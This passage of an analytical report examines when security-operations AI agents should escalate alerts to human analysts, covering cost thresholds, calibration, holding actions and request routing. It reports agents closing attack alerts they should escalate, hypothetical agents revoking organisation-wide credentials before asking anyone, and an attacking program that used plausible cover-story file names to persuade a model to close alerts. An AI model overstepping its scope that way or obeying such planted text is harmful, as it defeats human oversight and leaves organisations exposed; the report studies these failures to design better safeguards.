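If it asks, the organisation pays for the review and still loses whatever the analyst fails to catch:

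C_review + p × (1 − d) × C_miss

Asking is cheaper when

p × d × C_miss > C_review

Suppose a review costs $50, a missed attack costs $100,000 and the analyst catches 80% of attacks. The threshold for p is 50 / (0.8 × 100,000), or 0.0625%, so the system should ask whenever the chance of an attack exceeds one in 1,600. (The 80% is not a constant. It falls if analysts tend to accept a wrong "benign" verdict that arrives with the request.)

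This threshold would give any team more alerts than it could review. In a SOC that gets 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from real attacks, the average alert has a 0.1% chance of being an attack, so every alert qualifies for review before the agent has looked at it. The reviews would cost $500,000 a day but would still be justified under the rule, because analysts would catch eight attacks worth $800,000. However, if each review took 45 minutes, the time for a thorough investigation in Prophet Security's survey, the SOC would need more than 900 analysts a day.

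Published versions of the rule make different assumptions. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes that the person is always right. Under that assumption, a system should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − C_review/C_error, where C_review is the cost of a review and C_error is the cost of acting on a wrong answer. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

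*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) counts a review as a loss only when the alert turns out to be false. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being an attack. The paper adds a safety rule that escalates alerts below the threshold if the model is highly uncertain, but it defines high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%. Those alerts are already far above 9%, so the rule never changes a decision. A safety rule is needed for alerts that the model gives a near-zero chance of being an attack on very little evidence.

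All of these rules assume that the system would otherwise close the alert or accept an answer. If it would otherwise contain the threat, a request protects against a wrong containment instead. Let C_wrong be the cost of containing something harmless, and f the chance that the analyst wrongly approves doing so. Leaving aside the damage done while the system waits, asking is then cheaper when

(1 − p) × (1 − f) × C_wrong > C_review + p × (1 − d) × C_miss

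The last term accounts for the chance that an analyst calls off a containment that would have stopped a real attack. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of an attack and f is 5%. If isolating the wrong laptop costs $500, the left side is about $24 and the agent should go ahead. If the action would shut down a business system at a cost of $2 million, the left side is $95,000 and the right side is about $19,000, so the agent should ask. Impact needs its own trigger because the agent is equally confident in both cases.

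The effect of human review on detection depends on what the system does with alerts that no analyst reviews. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates a system that acts automatically on every flagged alert that no analyst reviews, with analysts who recognise 90% of attacks. When analysts reviewed all alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm probability fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts dismissed attacks that the system would have stopped. If a system closes unreviewed alerts instead, more review should raise detection.

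### Whether the system knows its own chances

The rule works well only if the estimate of p is accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so when it is 90% confident, it is right nine times out of ten.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and the moderation of online comments. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers usually told the model how accurate predictions of that kind had been, and they calculated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, while half of the models escalated most cases even at 90% accuracy. Neither model size nor model family explained the differences.

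Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on some comments.

Telling models what an error would cost worked best when they also reasoned at length before choosing. With both, GPT-5-mini's share of cost-optimal choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small model trained to calculate the expected cost step by step chose almost perfectly, even on a type of task left out of its training, but only when it was given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to do the calculation but not to estimate reliably how often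 it was wrong.

None of these tasks involved security, and newer models may behave differently, so the method matters more than the particular thresholds. A SOC has to measure when its own agent starts to ask for help on its own alerts, and measure again whenever the vendor changes the model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses an agent that updates its estimate throughout the task and turns to a stronger model when it expects to fail. How well this works still depends on calibration.

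### When analysts are scarce

C_review covers an analyst's pay but not the alert that the analyst would otherwise have examined. A price λ for each review corrects this:

p × d × C_miss > C_review + λ

The organisation raises λ until the expected number of requests matches what the team can handle. Suppose the team can handle 40 a day, and the fortieth most suspicious alert has a 2% chance of being an attack. Reviewing that alert is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $1,600. Subtracting the $50 cost of the review gives a λ of about $1,550, which raises the threshold from 0.0625% to 2%. λ also measures how short-staffed the SOC is. Reviewing the next alert in line would be worth nearly $1,600 and cost $50, but nobody is free to do it.

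If the penalty for asking for help is fixed, a system will ask too often at busy times and too rarely at quiet ones. Researchers on "learning to defer" study systems that learn which cases to pass to a person, and some of these systems take the queue into account. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the expected loss from accepting a model's answer with the full expected loss from deferring it, including the extra waiting that one more case will cause for later ones. The system may therefore send a doubtful answer to an expert when the queue is short but accept it when the queue is long, and it cannot defer any more cases once the queue is full.

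This would be dangerous in a SOC, because an attacker could fill the queue with a few hundred minor alerts, and the system would then close a serious alert that it would have escalated when the queue was short. Saketos and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions, where nobody was trying to overload the queue. A SOC could guard against this attack by exempting some triggers, such as high-impact actions and system faults, from the penalty for escalating, and by keeping some analyst time free for them.

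Analysts also differ in what they are good at and how much work they can take on. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) accounts for this in the review of fraud alerts by giving reviewers workload limits. There is little evidence from security. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system that reportedly deferred 37% fewer alerts while ranking them more accurately. However, its developers simulated the analysts' feedback, used a nonstandard measure of accuracy and did not disclose what they compared the system with.

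### How agents close alerts they should escalate

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) provides the best direct evidence on agents that fail to ask for help. Its test, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working alert system. The agent receives one alert and must search the surrounding records itself before it escalates or closes the alert. The sample contains 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack.

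The researchers compared five ways of organising an investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. One agent made a few searches and answered in a single pass. Another used the result of each search to choose the next. A third ran three separate investigations and took a majority vote. The last two reviewed their own work, one by criticising its answer and the other by writing and answering questions to check it.

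All five missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The single-pass agent missed the fewest, and the agent with checking questions missed the most, although it processed more than six times as much text.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. When none of its searches returned any records, the step-by-step agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety, although it shows only that one query had no matches, perhaps because the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled an account name.

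Agents that closed alerts after finding no records were wrong about as often as if they had closed alerts at random. Pooled across the five approaches, these agents closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts, so about 18% of the closures were wrong. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole sample.

Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. The self-criticising agent changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. The checking questions corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. The self-criticising agent made most of its reversals without reading any new record, so it was mainly reinterpreting what it had already read. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though a closed alert may not be reviewed again.

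Newer models probably judge evidence better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false positives among 135 alerts and still caught a high share of the attacks. But each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the test doesn't show whether a newer model could find the evidence itself.

### A challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to correct these habits. It divides the work among four components that share a record to which they can add but which they cannot rewrite:

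- The Strategist decides what to search for and commits to a verdict, citing evidence.
- The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software, and it labels each search as successful, empty or failed, so that a broken query cannot pass for a clean result.
- The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
- The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or orders another round of searching, up to a limit of three rounds.

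The Judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Escalating requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while closing requires either positive evidence of an innocent explanation or a search complete enough to justify stopping.

In one case, the Strategist classified seven successful email logins by one user within three minutes as an attack. The Adversary's counterargument was that there were no failed logins or outside connections, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

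On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, which is close to the minimum, since 18% were attack-related. Each alert took about 13 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents.

The result is impressive, but the sample was easier than it looks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity. Escalating everything from those two rules and closing the rest would have missed five attack alerts and sent no false requests. AIDA missed seven and sent about twelve false requests. Nobody could have known in advance that this simple policy would work so well, but it means the test contains few attacks that resemble ordinary work. AIDA caught only one of the five attack alerts that came from service scanning and privilege escalation (gaining more powerful access), though five is too few to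 support a conclusion.

It's also unclear how much the Adversary contributes. The researchers tested the system on 300 of the alerts, removing one role at a time. They scored each version by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. The full system scored 0.952. Letting the Adversary decide without a Judge lowered the score to 0.895 and raised false escalations from one to nine. Removing the Adversary lowered the score only to 0.946, well within the margin of error, and more than halved the amount of text processed.

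The Strategist alone scored 0.917, while the best of the five earlier approaches had scored 0.744 on the full sample. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the Strategist, which is told that finding no further evidence doesn't make an alert harmless. In the main test the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation, so it never escalated an attack that the Strategist had marked for closure.

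### Ten attacks among 10,000 alerts

AIDA's precision (the share of its escalated alerts that were real attacks) was 94.8%. It caught 218 attack alerts, so it must have also escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones, or 1.2%. At that rate, its precision would be much lower in a SOC where attacks are rare.

Now apply the same rates to a day with 10,000 alerts, ten of them from attacks:

| | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
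|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |
| Share escalated | 96.9% | 1.2% |
| Requests to analysts | about 10 | about 120 |

Only about one request in 13 would now be real, although the agent is as accurate as before. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on harmless alerts produces far more false alarms than there are attacks. Ndichu and colleagues trace this base-rate problem to work by Axelsson in 2000.

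The estimate is rough because it rests on a dozen errors. In a second test scenario, AIDA's results imply two false escalations among 317 harmless alerts. At that rate, it would make about 60 false requests a day instead of 120. Real alert volumes can also be much higher. Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at NCSA, about 0.01% of them tied to successful attacks. On a day with 100,000 alerts, AIDA's error rate in the main test would produce nearly 1,200 false requests.

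ALERT-BENCH also counts failed attempts as attacks. Almost all of its attack alerts come from someone probing a website for hidden pages or weak software, and any organisation with a public website sees a lot of this. At NCSA, at least 27% of alerts came from attempts that failed. An agent that escalated all of them would send between 6,000 and 36,000 requests a day, so a working SOC has to tell its agent which attempts to escalate.

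Under the cost rule, AIDA's division of the alerts would still be good. Each of the roughly 130 requests has about an 8% chance of being an attack, far above the threshold of 0.0625%, and only about one in 32,000 of the closed alerts would be an attack, far below it. The difficulty is finding analysts to read 130 cases a day. Grouping related alerts before asking can reduce that number. DeepCASE, a system in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, clusters similar sequences of events so that analysts judge each cluster once. It cut their workload by about 90% in an evaluation that included real company data.

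### What false alarms do to analysts

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether people respond worse when they get a dozen false requests for each real one, though it seems obvious that they would.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists, sorted simulated login alerts. False alarms made up 50% of the alerts for one group and 86% for the other. The 86% group took about 40% longer, and its median precision was much lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.80. But both groups caught a similar share of the real attacks, with medians of 0.86 and 0.83.

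The base-rate problem also explains most of the drop in precision. If the volunteers in the 86% group had judged alerts as well as those in the 50% group, their precision would still have fallen to about 0.39, because they saw fewer real attacks and more harmless alerts. The slowdown is therefore clearer evidence that false alarms affect people. Slow answers also do the most harm in the SOC with the most false requests.

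An hour-long laboratory experiment can't measure the effect of months of false alarms, and the earlier studies that *A Controlled Experiment* reviews are less reassuring. When experimenters told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, people acted on it about that often. When people couldn't check the alarms, they tended to accept all of them or ignore all of them. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people got worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, and that the effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless. In the example above, about 92% of requests would be false, which is between the rate at which the hour-long experiment found no loss of detection and the 99% at which Sawyer and Hancock found a clear loss.

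These findings suggest that a request should include enough evidence for the analyst to check it quickly. They are also a reason for an organisation to set λ higher than its current workload alone would justify, because each false request may slow the response to the next real one.

### The request that nobody receives

The most serious failure is when the system closes an alert that it should have escalated. The attack continues, and nobody knows there is anything to correct. The SOC's figures even improve, because analysts were interrupted one fewer time. The on-call rota, handover notes and analyst training can't help if the system never sends the request. A false request wastes an analyst's time, but the analyst can see that it was false and report it.

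A system that learns from its reviews can make this worse without anyone noticing. The system that Saketos and colleagues describe gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the case to an expert. If early luck leads it to overestimate its accuracy on one kind of case, it stops sending those cases and never gets the reviews that would correct the estimate. To prevent this, the system assumes the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with its reviews so far, which is zero for a kind of case that no expert has reviewed. A SOC can get some of the same benefit by having analysts examine a random sample of closed alerts.

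Some analysts who face a stream of false alarms also silence requests themselves by writing exclusions, which stop a detection rule from firing on a particular program or account. Ndichu and colleagues warn that blanket suppression creates blind spots that skilled attackers can use, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that suppressions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. For example, an exclusion written for a noisy backup program can remain after the program is gone and hide an intruder who uses the same program name.

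The usual technical method for deciding when to ask for help is out-of-distribution detection, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) defines as a model's ability to identify inputs that differ significantly from its training data. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and a high score can trigger a request. A separate score is useful because models can assign very high confidence to their outputs on inputs unlike their training data. It lets the system hand an unfamiliar alert to an analyst instead of closing it, even when the model assigns a 99% probability that the alert is harmless.

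Current detectors catch only some new attacks. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) tested a detector on four categories of attack that were absent from its training, all aimed at groups of cooperating AI agents. The detector caught 61.8% of these attacks on average, compared with 19.3% and 3.1% for two other methods. It did worst, at 52.2%, on attacks carried over from a different kind of task, which resembled normal reasoning. By the end of the test, it flagged 4.8% of normal activity. The same rate on 10,000 daily alerts would add about 480 false requests for help each day.

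The main limitation, which better detectors would not remove, is that an event's unfamiliarity does not show whether it is dangerous. As Ndichu and colleagues point out, detectors that look for unusual activity can't tell a new threat from a new but harmless event, such as the first night of a new backup system. They can also miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the company's own tools, because little of that activity is unusual. In ALERT-BENCH, three attack alerts had log lines identical to those of harmless alerts except for the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three, and no measure of unfamiliarity that used only those lines could have separated them from the harmless ones.

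A novelty detector that works on alerts also depends on another tool to raise them. Yang and colleagues matched 11 successful attacks against NCSA's network alerts and found that the alerts could not have revealed four of the attacks. An agent that starts from those alerts would have had no reason to ask for help with those four.

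## Deciding what the system does while it waits for an answer

While an agent waits for an analyst to answer, ransomware keeps encrypting files and an intruder keeps looking for other machines. The agent therefore needs instructions for what to do in the minutes before an answer arrives, and for what to do if none does.

### The time budget

A handoff can work only if everything the analyst has to do fits into the time before serious harm:

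T_acknowledge + T_understand + T_decide + T_act < T_harm

Suppose an analyst takes 5 minutes to acknowledge a request, 10 to understand the case, 5 to decide and 2 to act, or 22 minutes in all. If the intruder needs 30 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, the analyst finishes with 8 minutes to spare. If the intruder needs only 15, the analyst finishes 7 minutes too late and has two compromised machines to deal with.

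Security companies call this interval the breakout time and often publish its average. An average is a poor choice for T_harm, because a team that can only just keep up with the median intruder will be late for half of all intrusions. In the 2021 break-in at NCSA, the attacker was downloading files to the server two minutes after getting in, before the analyst in this example would have acknowledged the request.

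The same caution applies to the 22 minutes, which describe an ordinary night. If acknowledging takes 25 minutes on a bad night, the total is 42. Kang and colleagues judge a team by the 95th percentile of its override times, which only the slowest 5% exceed. This is a better figure for planning than the average.

Detection also uses part of the time budget, because an attack begins before the alert. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company network modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. On one simulated run, the detection system that Canale recommends took a median of 95 seconds to notice an attack, and its language model took about seven seconds for each alert it examined. These delays are small beside the analyst's 22 minutes, but they grow quickly under load. When events arrived faster than another of the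 systems could process them, queueing the excess lost no attacks but delayed detection by hours or days, while dropping it kept the delay to about a minute but lost some attacks.

Better tools and training can shorten the analyst's part, but are unlikely to cut it to two minutes. For the fastest attacks, an organisation can make the decision beforehand, through preset limits, or slow the attack down with a holding action, a limited and reversible measure that the system takes while it waits. A holding action lengthens T_harm without changing the analyst's 22 minutes.

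### How driving rules fix the wait

Regulators have already had to decide how long a machine should wait for a person. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Its term for a request to intervene is a "transition demand", and it sets out what the car does after issuing one:

| Time since the demand | What the car does |
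|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving; it may slow down but normally may not stop |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on, unless the driver takes over |
| After the stop | Switches the system off and stays put until a person drives |

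The ten seconds are a minimum, so that the car doesn't start the manoeuvre before the driver has had time to respond. A car with a severe fault may start it at once. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes hard or swerves without waiting for the driver.

For events that the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop before the event if the driver never responded. At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed while it waits covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, takes about another 160 metres. The car therefore has to ask at least 520 metres before the motorway ends.

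The same calculation works for a security agent. If an analyst needs 22 minutes and the fallback takes three, the agent has to ask at least 25 minutes before the harm it is trying to prevent. It can seldom do this with an intruder, because it usually doesn't know when the intruder will act, but it can with scheduled events, such as the start of a maintenance period in which the agent may no longer act alone, or the end of the last analyst's shift.

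The United Nations regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before it needs them. The car must demand that the driver take over if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. A SOC could easily add a similar check. If the on-call analyst hasn't confirmed the start of a shift, the agent could look for a replacement before an incident occurs.

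If the driver doesn't respond, the UN regulation lets a car stop in its own lane when it can't change lanes by itself. China's draft rules from February 2026 are stricter and would require a Level 3 car to move out of the way of traffic and stop, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

China issued the final standard, GB 44721-2026, in July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the standard defines what triggers a minimum risk manoeuvre and how the car carries it out, and it requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. That summary mentions no fixed number of seconds.

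A rule that makes Level 3 cars pull over moves part of the fallback from the driver to the car, so these cars are designed to rely less on the driver taking over.

A car that has stopped safely still needs someone to deal with it. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, rules that Shanghai published in November for tests of driverless vehicles require the operator to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes. Security teams tend to forget this second deadline, but a quarantined server also stays isolated until someone deals with it.

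### Why a network has no safe stop

Under all of these driving rules, the system can end by stopping the car. Even then, the United Nations regulation requires only a stopping place with "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". No comparable minimal risk condition suits most machines on a network.

Suppose an agent finds signs of ransomware on a hospital server that holds medication records. If it isolates the server, nurses can no longer look up doses and allergies. If it leaves the server connected, the ransomware may encrypt the records and spread to the laboratory and the backups. Patients could be harmed either way. Shutting the server down would be no better, because it would also make the records unavailable and would erase any evidence in the server's memory.

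The balance also changes with time. The wards may manage on paper for half an hour but not for a whole night, so isolating the server does little harm at first and a great deal later. Leaving it connected may do most of its damage in the first few minutes. This favours isolating the server briefly and making a person decide whether to continue. But the agent can't work out from network records how long the wards can manage on paper, so the hospital has to give it a time limit for each server in advance.

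Kang and colleagues take a similar position from an engineering perspective, requiring a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action and a documented "minimum-risk fallback" for every high-impact one. If a rollback rehearsal fails or exceeds its time limit, the agent loses the authority to act until it passes a new test. Tying the fallback to the action is sensible, but the hospital example suggests that it should also depend on the machine, since isolating a medication server is technically the same action as isolating a canteen till.

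### Holding actions

A good holding action slows an attacker much more than it disturbs everyone else. Kang and colleagues list several that an agent could use in place of locking out a whole organisation, and short isolation belongs with them:

| Holding action | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Short isolation | Cuts one machine off the network for a set number of minutes | Interrupts everything else the machine does |
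| Rate limiting | Caps how many files, logins or requests a program or account can process per minute | Slows the attack but lets it continue |
| Step-up authentication | Makes a user prove their identity again by a stronger method | Does little if the intruder controls the user's own device |
| Source-scoped blocking | Refuses traffic from one address or network | An intruder can switch to another address |
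| Selective hold | Delays one suspicious operation, such as a bulk export, and lets the rest through | The agent has to pick the right operation |

Rate limiting would have suited the file-renaming case, in which an agent mistook an approved migration for ransomware. Suppose the server holds 60,000 files and a program is renaming 6,000 a minute. Left alone, ransomware would finish in ten minutes, before the analyst's 22 minutes were up. If the agent caps renaming at 300 files a minute, the attacker gets through only 6,600 files in those 22 minutes, or 11% of the total. If the program is the migration, the cap delays it, but customers can still use the service.

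Holding actions should normally expire by themselves, so that a mistake doesn't last until somebody notices it. But expiry also determines what happens if nobody answers. A 15-minute quarantine ends seven minutes before the analyst in the example is ready to act, and if the threat is real, the intruder gets the machine back. The hold has to last longer than the team takes to respond when it is slow, or the agent needs permission to renew it. Unlimited renewals would make a short quarantine permanent, so the organisation should also cap their number and have the agent send a new request with each one.

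Letting a measure expire is safest when wrongly applying it and wrongly lifting it would both do little harm. If a block on an internet address expires and the activity resumes, the agent can block the address again, but reconnecting a server infected with ransomware is much harder to undo.

### What silence should mean

If nobody answers, the agent can carry out the full containment it proposed, do nothing, or fall back to a smaller action. Which is best depends on how likely the attack is and on what each choice costs while the agent waits. Let p be the chance that the attack is real and D the damage an unhindered attack does per minute. If an action prevents a share r of that damage and costs b per minute in disruption, the expected cost of each minute of waiting is

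p × (1 − r) × D + b

Suppose an attack on a customer-facing server would do $5,000 of damage a minute. Isolating the server would prevent 95% of the damage but cost $2,000 a minute in lost business. Limiting file changes would cost $200 a minute but prevent only half the damage, because it would slow encryption but not stop the intruder from copying data.

| Default on silence | Cost per minute at p = 5% | At p = 30% | At p = 90% |
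|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $250 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| Limit file changes | $325 | $950 | $2,450 |
| Isolate the server | $2,013 | $2,075 | $2,225 |

With these numbers, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when the chance of an attack is below 8%, isolation has the lowest above 80%, and the smaller action has the lowest in between. Most cases that an agent hands to a person should fall in that middle range, because the agent asks when it is unsure. This is the main argument for making a smaller action the usual default, but it depends on a reasonable estimate of p, and language models often misjudge their own accuracy.

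The comparison leaves out the length of the wait because the harm from every option grows steadily, so a longer wait doesn't change which option does the least harm. The length does matter when the harm would jump suddenly, as when an intruder is about to reach the backups or a ward runs out of paper forms. The agent should then have instructions for what to do at a particular time, as well as at a particular probability.

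For the renaming server, an organisation might have the agent limit file changes as soon as it sends the request, then try the next person on the paging chain if nobody has acknowledged after five minutes. After ten minutes, the agent would isolate the server, but only if new evidence has made an attack much more likely and the agent's written scope allows the step. Silence alone shouldn't trigger isolation, because a missing reply is not evidence about the server, and the agent would be taking drastic action in a doubtful case merely because the rota failed.

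If the request never reached anyone because someone disabled the paging system, however, the agent can fairly count that as evidence of an attack. An intruder can also exploit whichever default the organisation picks, by blocking the request if the agent does nothing without an answer, or by faking an attack if the agent shuts servers down. If the agent takes a smaller action instead, the intruder gains less from either trick.

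### A simulation of acting without waiting

Canale used the simulated network to compare waiting for a person with acting at once. The test covered 73 attacks over a day and a half, mixed with harmless activity that resembled them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert before the system acted. Under the other, a language model immediately isolated the user or machine if it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert if it judged the activity benign, and sent all other alerts to a person.

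| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16, of which 2 hit harmless activity |

The detection stage found only 39 of the 73 attacks, so neither policy could have contained the other 34. Of the 39, people contained 32 and the automatic policy contained 17.

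The automatic policy contained 15 fewer attacks because the model closed alerts as well as acting on them. Of the 76 alerts a day, the model acted on 16 and passed six to analysts, so it must have closed about 54 without anyone looking at them. In Canale's separate triage tests on the same 73 attacks, language models left between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks without an open alert, and the difference of 15 is in the middle of that range. The model had therefore probably judged most of the missing attacks benign, and reacting faster would not have helped with them.

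This also makes the two medians hard to compare, since each covers only the attacks that its own policy contained. If all 39 detected attacks are ranked by time to containment under each policy, the middle one was contained under human review but never under automatic containment. The 28.7 minutes are also partly an assumption, because the simulator drew each reviewer's delay from a distribution based on working hours. A real team could be much faster or slower, and might make mistakes at 76 reviews a day.

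Two wrong actions out of 16 is 12.5 per cent. Slankamenac, the security architect who favours letting agents take reversible steps, would accept only one or two per cent. Raising the required confidence to 95 per cent helped only a little, with 1.3 wrong actions out of 14 a day. The proportion would be worse in ordinary use. The simulated company had 200 employees and about 49 attacks a day, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real company sees. With far fewer attacks, the agent would make far fewer correct isolations, but the harmless engineers would still be there, and it might go on isolating about two of them a day.

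An attacker can also persuade the model to close an alert. Canale gave an attacking program control of text that a real intruder could write, such as the name of a malicious file, and let it retry after each verdict. A small Gemini model closed 19 of 46 attacks with no persuasion, and the attacking program got it to close 56% of the remaining 27 within eight attempts. The program succeeded less often against a larger model, Gemini 4, in 17% of cases within four attempts. The texts that worked were plausible cover stories, not commands to the model. One file name included a ticket number and presented the file as a debugging session that engineers had authorised.

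The automatic policy let the model both isolate and close, but a SOC can allow one without the other. If the model could isolate when it was confident but had to leave every other alert for a person, its wrong "benign" verdicts would only take up analysts' time. Canale didn't simulate that response policy, but did test a detection system that restricts closing. Fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only if it is at least 90% confident. Over three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. On three new runs it lost four of 23, so the restriction reduces the number of lost attacks but doesn't eliminate them.

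Canale recommends limiting automatic responses to a narrow set of actions in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect little. The simulation supports this, though its numbers come from one invented network and shouldn't be used to predict how a particular SOC would perform.

### Two failures in which the agent acted first

Kang and colleagues work through two hypothetical cases in which an agent takes a drastic step before anyone can answer. The cases help find gaps in a design but, being hypothetical, can't show how often such failures happen.

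One case is the file migration, where the agent fails the audit's test of scope because nobody had told it about the migration. It passes the tests of record-keeping, human override and rollback. So a person could have stepped in quickly and the organisation could undo everything, but customers still lost the service, because a fast rollback can shorten an outage but can't prevent one.

Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and would suspend the agent's authority if it kept making the same mistake on the same class of critical machine. Waiting for a second sign takes time, and a limit on file changes would be a good safeguard during the wait.

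The pass for human override is doubtful. The paper treats all the agent's actions as reversible automation, although its own framework classes one of them, freezing the account of a critical program, as high-impact. Under that stricter category, being able to reverse the freeze later would not be enough, and the audit would have to check who had authorised it.

In the other case, maintenance leaves some clocks slightly wrong. Many login systems ask for a six-digit code that both the user's phone and the server calculate from the current time. When the clocks disagree, correct codes fail. An agent that protects accounts detects a burst of failed logins and mistakes it for credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other sites. The agent revokes credentials across the whole organisation and locks out legitimate users before it escalates to a person.

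By that point the message is no longer really a request, because the only decision left is how to repair the damage. The audit fails the agent on human oversight as well as scope. Kang and colleagues also find that the agent had no signal that maintenance was under way, that nobody had tested it with drifting clocks, and that it had no cap on how many accounts one action could affect. A cap would probably have been the most valuable of these safeguards, because it would have limited the harm even from causes nobody had thought to test.

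They would take organisation-wide revocation away from the agent and require both the SOC supervisor and the person responsible for the identity system to approve it. If clocks are out of step or maintenance is under way, the agent should only give advice or halt, and smaller measures such as rate limiting and step-up authentication should replace revocation. This leaves a gap at night, because an agent that can only advise needs a person's approval even for the smaller measures. The organisation would have to authorise those in advance for them to work as holding actions.

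If the stronger method used for step-up authentication is another time-based code, it will fail for the same reason as the first, and the holding action will cause the lockout it was meant to prevent. A physical security key that doesn't rely on the clock would avoid this.

If the agent revokes every credential in the organisation, it could lock analysts out of the tools they need to read the request and reverse the action. Analysts need emergency accounts that the agent can't revoke and that work when the ordinary login system doesn't.

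## Who receives the request and what it should say

A holding action gives an analyst time to answer a request, but only if the request reaches the analyst. Many messages from security tools are notices, which only report that something has happened, such as a scan finding malware on a laptop. A request to intervene also gives a particular person a decision to make and a deadline for making it.

The recipient of a notice can reasonably read it, understand it and go back to other work, but if they do the same after a request, the system lacks a decision that it depends on. The same words can be either. "Malware found on server 12" is a notice if the agent has already removed the malware, and ought to be a request if the agent has left it for someone else. SAE makes the same distinction for alerts in cars.

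### Getting the request to someone who will take it

The agent should address the request to one named person on the rota. If it writes to a shared mailbox or a chat channel with twenty members, each reader can assume somebody else has the case. The person also needs the authority to decide. An analyst who is not allowed to isolate a production server can only pass the request on, which takes minutes.

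The request has to go through a channel that interrupts the analyst, such as a phone call or a page that sounds even in silent mode. Either will wake someone at three in the morning, whereas people read email and ticket queues when they get round to it.

Next, the recipient acknowledges the request by pressing a button or replying to say they are taking the case. Delivery and read receipts are not enough, because they show only that the message reached a phone or was opened. If the recipient doesn't acknowledge the request before a timeout, the agent sends it to a second person.

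The time budget limits how many people the agent can try. The analyst in the earlier example needs 17 minutes after acknowledging a request, so if serious harm is 30 minutes away, the agent has 13 minutes to find someone. With a five-minute timeout, a second person who accepts at the last moment would finish after 27 minutes, but a third would finish after 32, too late. A SOC that wants three people on the list needs a timeout of about four minutes, or an agent that calls the second and third people at the same time.

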